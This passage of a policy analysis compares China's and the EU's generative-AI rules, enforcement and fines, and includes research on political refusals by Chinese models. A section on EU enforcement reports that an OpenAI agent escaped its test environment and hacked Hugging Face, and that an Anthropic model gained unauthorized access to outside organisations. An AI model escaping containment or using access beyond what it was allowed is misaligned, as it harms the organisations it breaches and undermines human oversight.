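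These duties have applied since August 2026. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code of practice on AI-generated content, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

Both regimes require a hidden mark that software can read and, for misleading content, a notice that people can see. China also requires platforms to look for the marks, while Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no duty on a platform that only hosts someone else's image. A company that sells an image generator in both markets could probably use much of the same marking technology, though it would have to meet China's metadata format.

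### Exemptions and fines

The Interim Measures exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public, but they don't mention open-source models. A provider that runs an open model as a public service or offers it through a programming interface clearly has to comply. It is less clear whether a developer that only publishes a model for others to download must do so.

The EU exempts some open-source developers from part of the general-purpose AI rules. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, it need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and open-source systems remain subject to the bans and the labelling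 rules.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. For penalties, Article 21 refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

The Commission can fine a GPAI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can impose the same fine on developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. The maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules is also the same, but it rises to 7% of turnover or €35 million for breaches of the Act's bans, including the new one on intimate images.

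### The Commission's first enforcement steps

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the procedure, including how developers must give access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings. The AI Office also opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on GPAI models and whistleblowers.

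Mätzler reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

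AI companies had a series of security incidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic, another US developer, gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesperson warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control.

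Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients of its requests. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

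According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November. Published accounts up to 2 December describe requests for information but no fine and no restriction on a model.

The case may depend on an exemption. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the Act still applies, but it is doubtful whether an agent's escape counts as such a test. The Interim Measures similarly exempt models not yet open to the public.

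## Shared regulatory logic or content control?

China and the EU both use registers, safety assessments and labels, but commentators disagree about what the Chinese versions are for. Some think the two regimes follow much the same regulatory logic. Others think the Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what people read and say online, or see them as part of China's industrial policy. These views can all be partly right, since one rule can serve several purposes, but they differ most over which purpose takes priority when two conflict.

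### The case for a shared logic

Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023), a law firm's commentary on the Interim Measures, argues that regulators in China, the EU and the UK want broadly similar things: good input data, limits on harmful output, and more safety, transparency and accountability. The firm saw the final text as a sign that the regimes were already converging. It thought the Measures' call for "categorised and graded" regulation might lead to a risk-based system like the EU's. It treated the public-opinion test as an early example, because only services that meet it need a security assessment.

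Later rules made the two regimes more similar. Both now put most duties on providers, require some assessment before release, and require hidden marks in AI-generated files. China also has a lighter procedure for applications that run on an already filed model. The firm also expected Chinese rules to become less prescriptive, but that prediction has been less accurate. The 2025 national standard contains many fixed numerical requirements, such as the 90% pass mark for safe answers.

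In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) argues more narrowly that other countries can learn from the structure of the Chinese rules even if they reject the content. Disclosure requirements, model audits and technical standards can serve purposes "ranging from authoritarian controls on speech to democratic oversight of automated decisionmaking". This supports the idea of shared tools, but it also makes such tools weak evidence of a shared purpose.

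China's algorithm registry, for example, works as a form of approval before launch, whereas registration in the EU database involves no official review. The British register that Pi and colleagues studied involves no official review either.

Both regimes are "risk-based", but they also grade risk differently, and in China the risk includes people organizing or forming opinions that the authorities dislike. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), likewise contrasts a "rights-based" EU model with a "state-centric" Chinese one. It counts themes in policy documents, which is only a rough guide to how the rules work.

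### Where the Chinese rules came from

The history of the rules supports the content-control reading. Sheehan traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what each user saw. The Party thought this threatened its power to set the public agenda. Between 2017 and 2019, it also came to see deepfakes as a major threat. Tencent, another large technology company, promoted "deep synthesis" as a blander term for the technology, and that term was used in the title of the rules.

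The CAC finished the Deep Synthesis Provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions formally covered most generative AI, but officials thought that rules written for deepfakes would not deal well with text from chatbots. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures less than five months later.

According to Sheehan, the CAC exists to control online content. In the first wave of AI rules, it raised its concerns with the Party leadership, drafted the rules and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories. Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep this lead once regulation moved on to subjects such as self-driving cars and frontier research.

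The same history explains why the rules protect workers and consumers. Journalists and academics had documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the resulting public anger led officials to add protections for these workers. The articles on price discrimination came out of the government's 2021 crackdown on large technology platforms. The Deep Synthesis Provisions protect people whose faces or voices others want to copy.

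In Sheehan's account, information control is the overriding goal of China's rules, but not the only one. The second goal is to address AI's effects on people's lives, and the third is to make China a world leader in AI. Setting an example for other countries' regulators is only a small bonus.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

If the rules control political content, Chinese models' answers to political questions should show it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times per model in separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

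When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, so the Chinese and American models differ less clearly in accuracy than in how often they refuse to answer.

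It is harder to tell whether the rules caused the refusals or the models picked them up from training data that decades of censorship had already shaped. Pan and Xu tried three checks:

- **Language:** The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text played a part. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages.
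- **Sensitivity:** On 30 less sensitive questions, the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This makes weaker technology or general caution an unlikely explanation.
- **Timing:** The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least among the Chinese models.

These checks are inconclusive. A model trained largely on censored text could lack the same information when answering in English, especially on the most sensitive topics. ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain its openness. They do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

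The refusals still suggest that developers deliberately blocked these topics. A model trained on no text about a protest would be more likely to give a vague or false answer than to refuse. But China censored online platforms long before it had AI rules, so companies might have blocked these topics even without the Interim Measures.

Other research supports both explanations. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that was 91% accurate at telling sanitized Chinese text from other text, and found signs of censorship in every model tested. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. They found that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differed from those aimed at users abroad. Training data alone would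 not obviously produce that difference, but either regulation or customer demand could.

Pan and Xu's results may also be out of date. The newest Chinese model they tested was a 2025 version of DeepSeek, and the national standard that limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5% took effect only that November. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, which can miss the extra filters in consumer apps. In manual tests, they saw services end and delete whole conversations.

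### The case for industrial policy

The CAC softened the Interim Measures considerably between the draft of April 2023 and the final text of July. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023), from a business advisory firm, sees the final version as more accommodating to the industry. Its comparison and Slaughter and May's show these main changes:

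| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Accuracy | Training data and output must be true and accurate | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve both |
| Illegal output | Retraining within three months | Retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Real-name checks | No such requirement |
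| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | None of its own; other laws apply |
| Promotion of AI | No separate section | New section supporting innovation |

Sheehan said the draft's standard for training data might be impossible to meet, because developers collect text from millions of websites. The final text gives "development" and "security" equal importance.

But the CAC kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values," and China Briefing points out that the final text added a duty to explain training data and algorithms to inspectors. Dropping the real-name checks may have changed little, since the Deep Synthesis Provisions already require users to register under their real names. The CAC made concessions mainly on technical demands and deadlines. This fits Sheehan's view that economic ambitions affect how strict the rules are, but that information control comes first.

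Pi and colleagues describe the filing system as partly a tool of industrial policy, because several local governments pay companies that complete it. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the Recommendation Provisions for not filing. The payment could therefore give a company there a stronger reason to file than the fine does.

The subsidies are weaker evidence of why the national filing system exists. A city that wants to attract AI companies has its own reasons to pay them, and filing is a convenient sign that a company has a real product. Neither the subsidies nor the softer final text explains why the CAC would ask a chatbot developer for a list of blocked keywords.

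### What the CAC punishes

The CAC has run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI. The campaign that began in April 2025 targeted face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels (CGTN, *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) gives the first results. The CAC's Shanghai office pursued six types of violation, including tools that undress people in photos and unregistered AI services (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025).

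The 2026 campaign had a wider range of targets. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature, and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. The CAC's report on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), adds missing filings, weak safety filters, missing labels and data poisoning (feeding corrupted data to an AI model). The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

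| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalized | AI products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, April–June 2025 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| Shanghai only, April–June 2025 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 | About 2,700 |
| National, first phase of 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| National, second phase of 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

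Between these campaigns, the authorities penalized another 13,421 accounts over unlabelled AI content, including invented stories and impersonations of public figures (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026).

None of these totals separates political content from fraud, missing filings or harm to users, so they don't measure how much enforcement served each purpose. They also may not be comparable with one another. If the national total for 2025 includes Shanghai's, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items removed.

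Many of the stated targets, such as cloned voices and undressing tools, harm identifiable people, and a European regulator would recognize them as problems. Targeting others, such as distorted classics and "harmful values", is content control in a broad sense, even when the material has nothing to do with dissent. "False information" could mean a scam or a politically unwelcome rumour. The stated targets do not include delivery workers' conditions or price discrimination, which other agencies can pursue under labour and consumer law.

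*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) discusses a batch of cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image-generation service inside the messaging app WeChat without visible labels, hidden marks or a security assessment, and the regulator took the service offline. A company in Jiangsu gave users access to several large models through two websites, also without a security assessment. The regulator warned the company and ordered it to correct the fault.

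Both cases were mainly about missing labels or assessments, though the regulator also found "content-security risks", a phrase that could cover anything from pornography to politics. HexCode warns that companies can't assume all the legal duties fall on the developer of the underlying model.

Such cases don't show that political control is a minor part of the system. A chatbot has to pass a test on political content before it launches, so the worst political failures should rarely reach the public or appear in later penalties. Published penalties therefore probably overstate the share of fraud and missing paperwork in the CAC's work. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams auditing models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. They also quote the CAC's report on the 2025 campaign, in which the CAC credits two companies with better blocking of politically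 sensitive and pornographic content.

### Are China's aims widening?

In recent enforcement, the CAC has shown some interest in security beyond content. Its report on the first phase praises MiniMax, an AI developer, for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek for screening its training data for malicious samples. These are examples of good company practice rather than new legal duties.

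China's amended Cybersecurity Law has applied since 1 January 2026. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that it now has provisions on AI and a wider reach outside China. Its effect on developers will depend on the detailed rules that agencies write under it.

Separate rules for AI services that interact with users in a human-like way took effect in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. China is therefore still adding rules for one type of service at a time.

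China has promised a comprehensive AI law but has not yet passed one. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, said the country would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, gives no date for a draft. At the annual parliamentary session earlier in the year, the justice minister had promised faster work on AI legislation, and the planning commission had called for a faster process in July.

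Some reports linked the November plan to the fear that AI could escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that the planned protections have been described as among the most comprehensive against that danger. But neither Wang's remarks, as Caixin reported them, nor the current test standard explicitly mentions the danger.

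Standards for the whole life cycle would still be a significant change if China made them binding, because they could apply to models that a company is developing or testing but has not released. The Interim Measures exempt those models.
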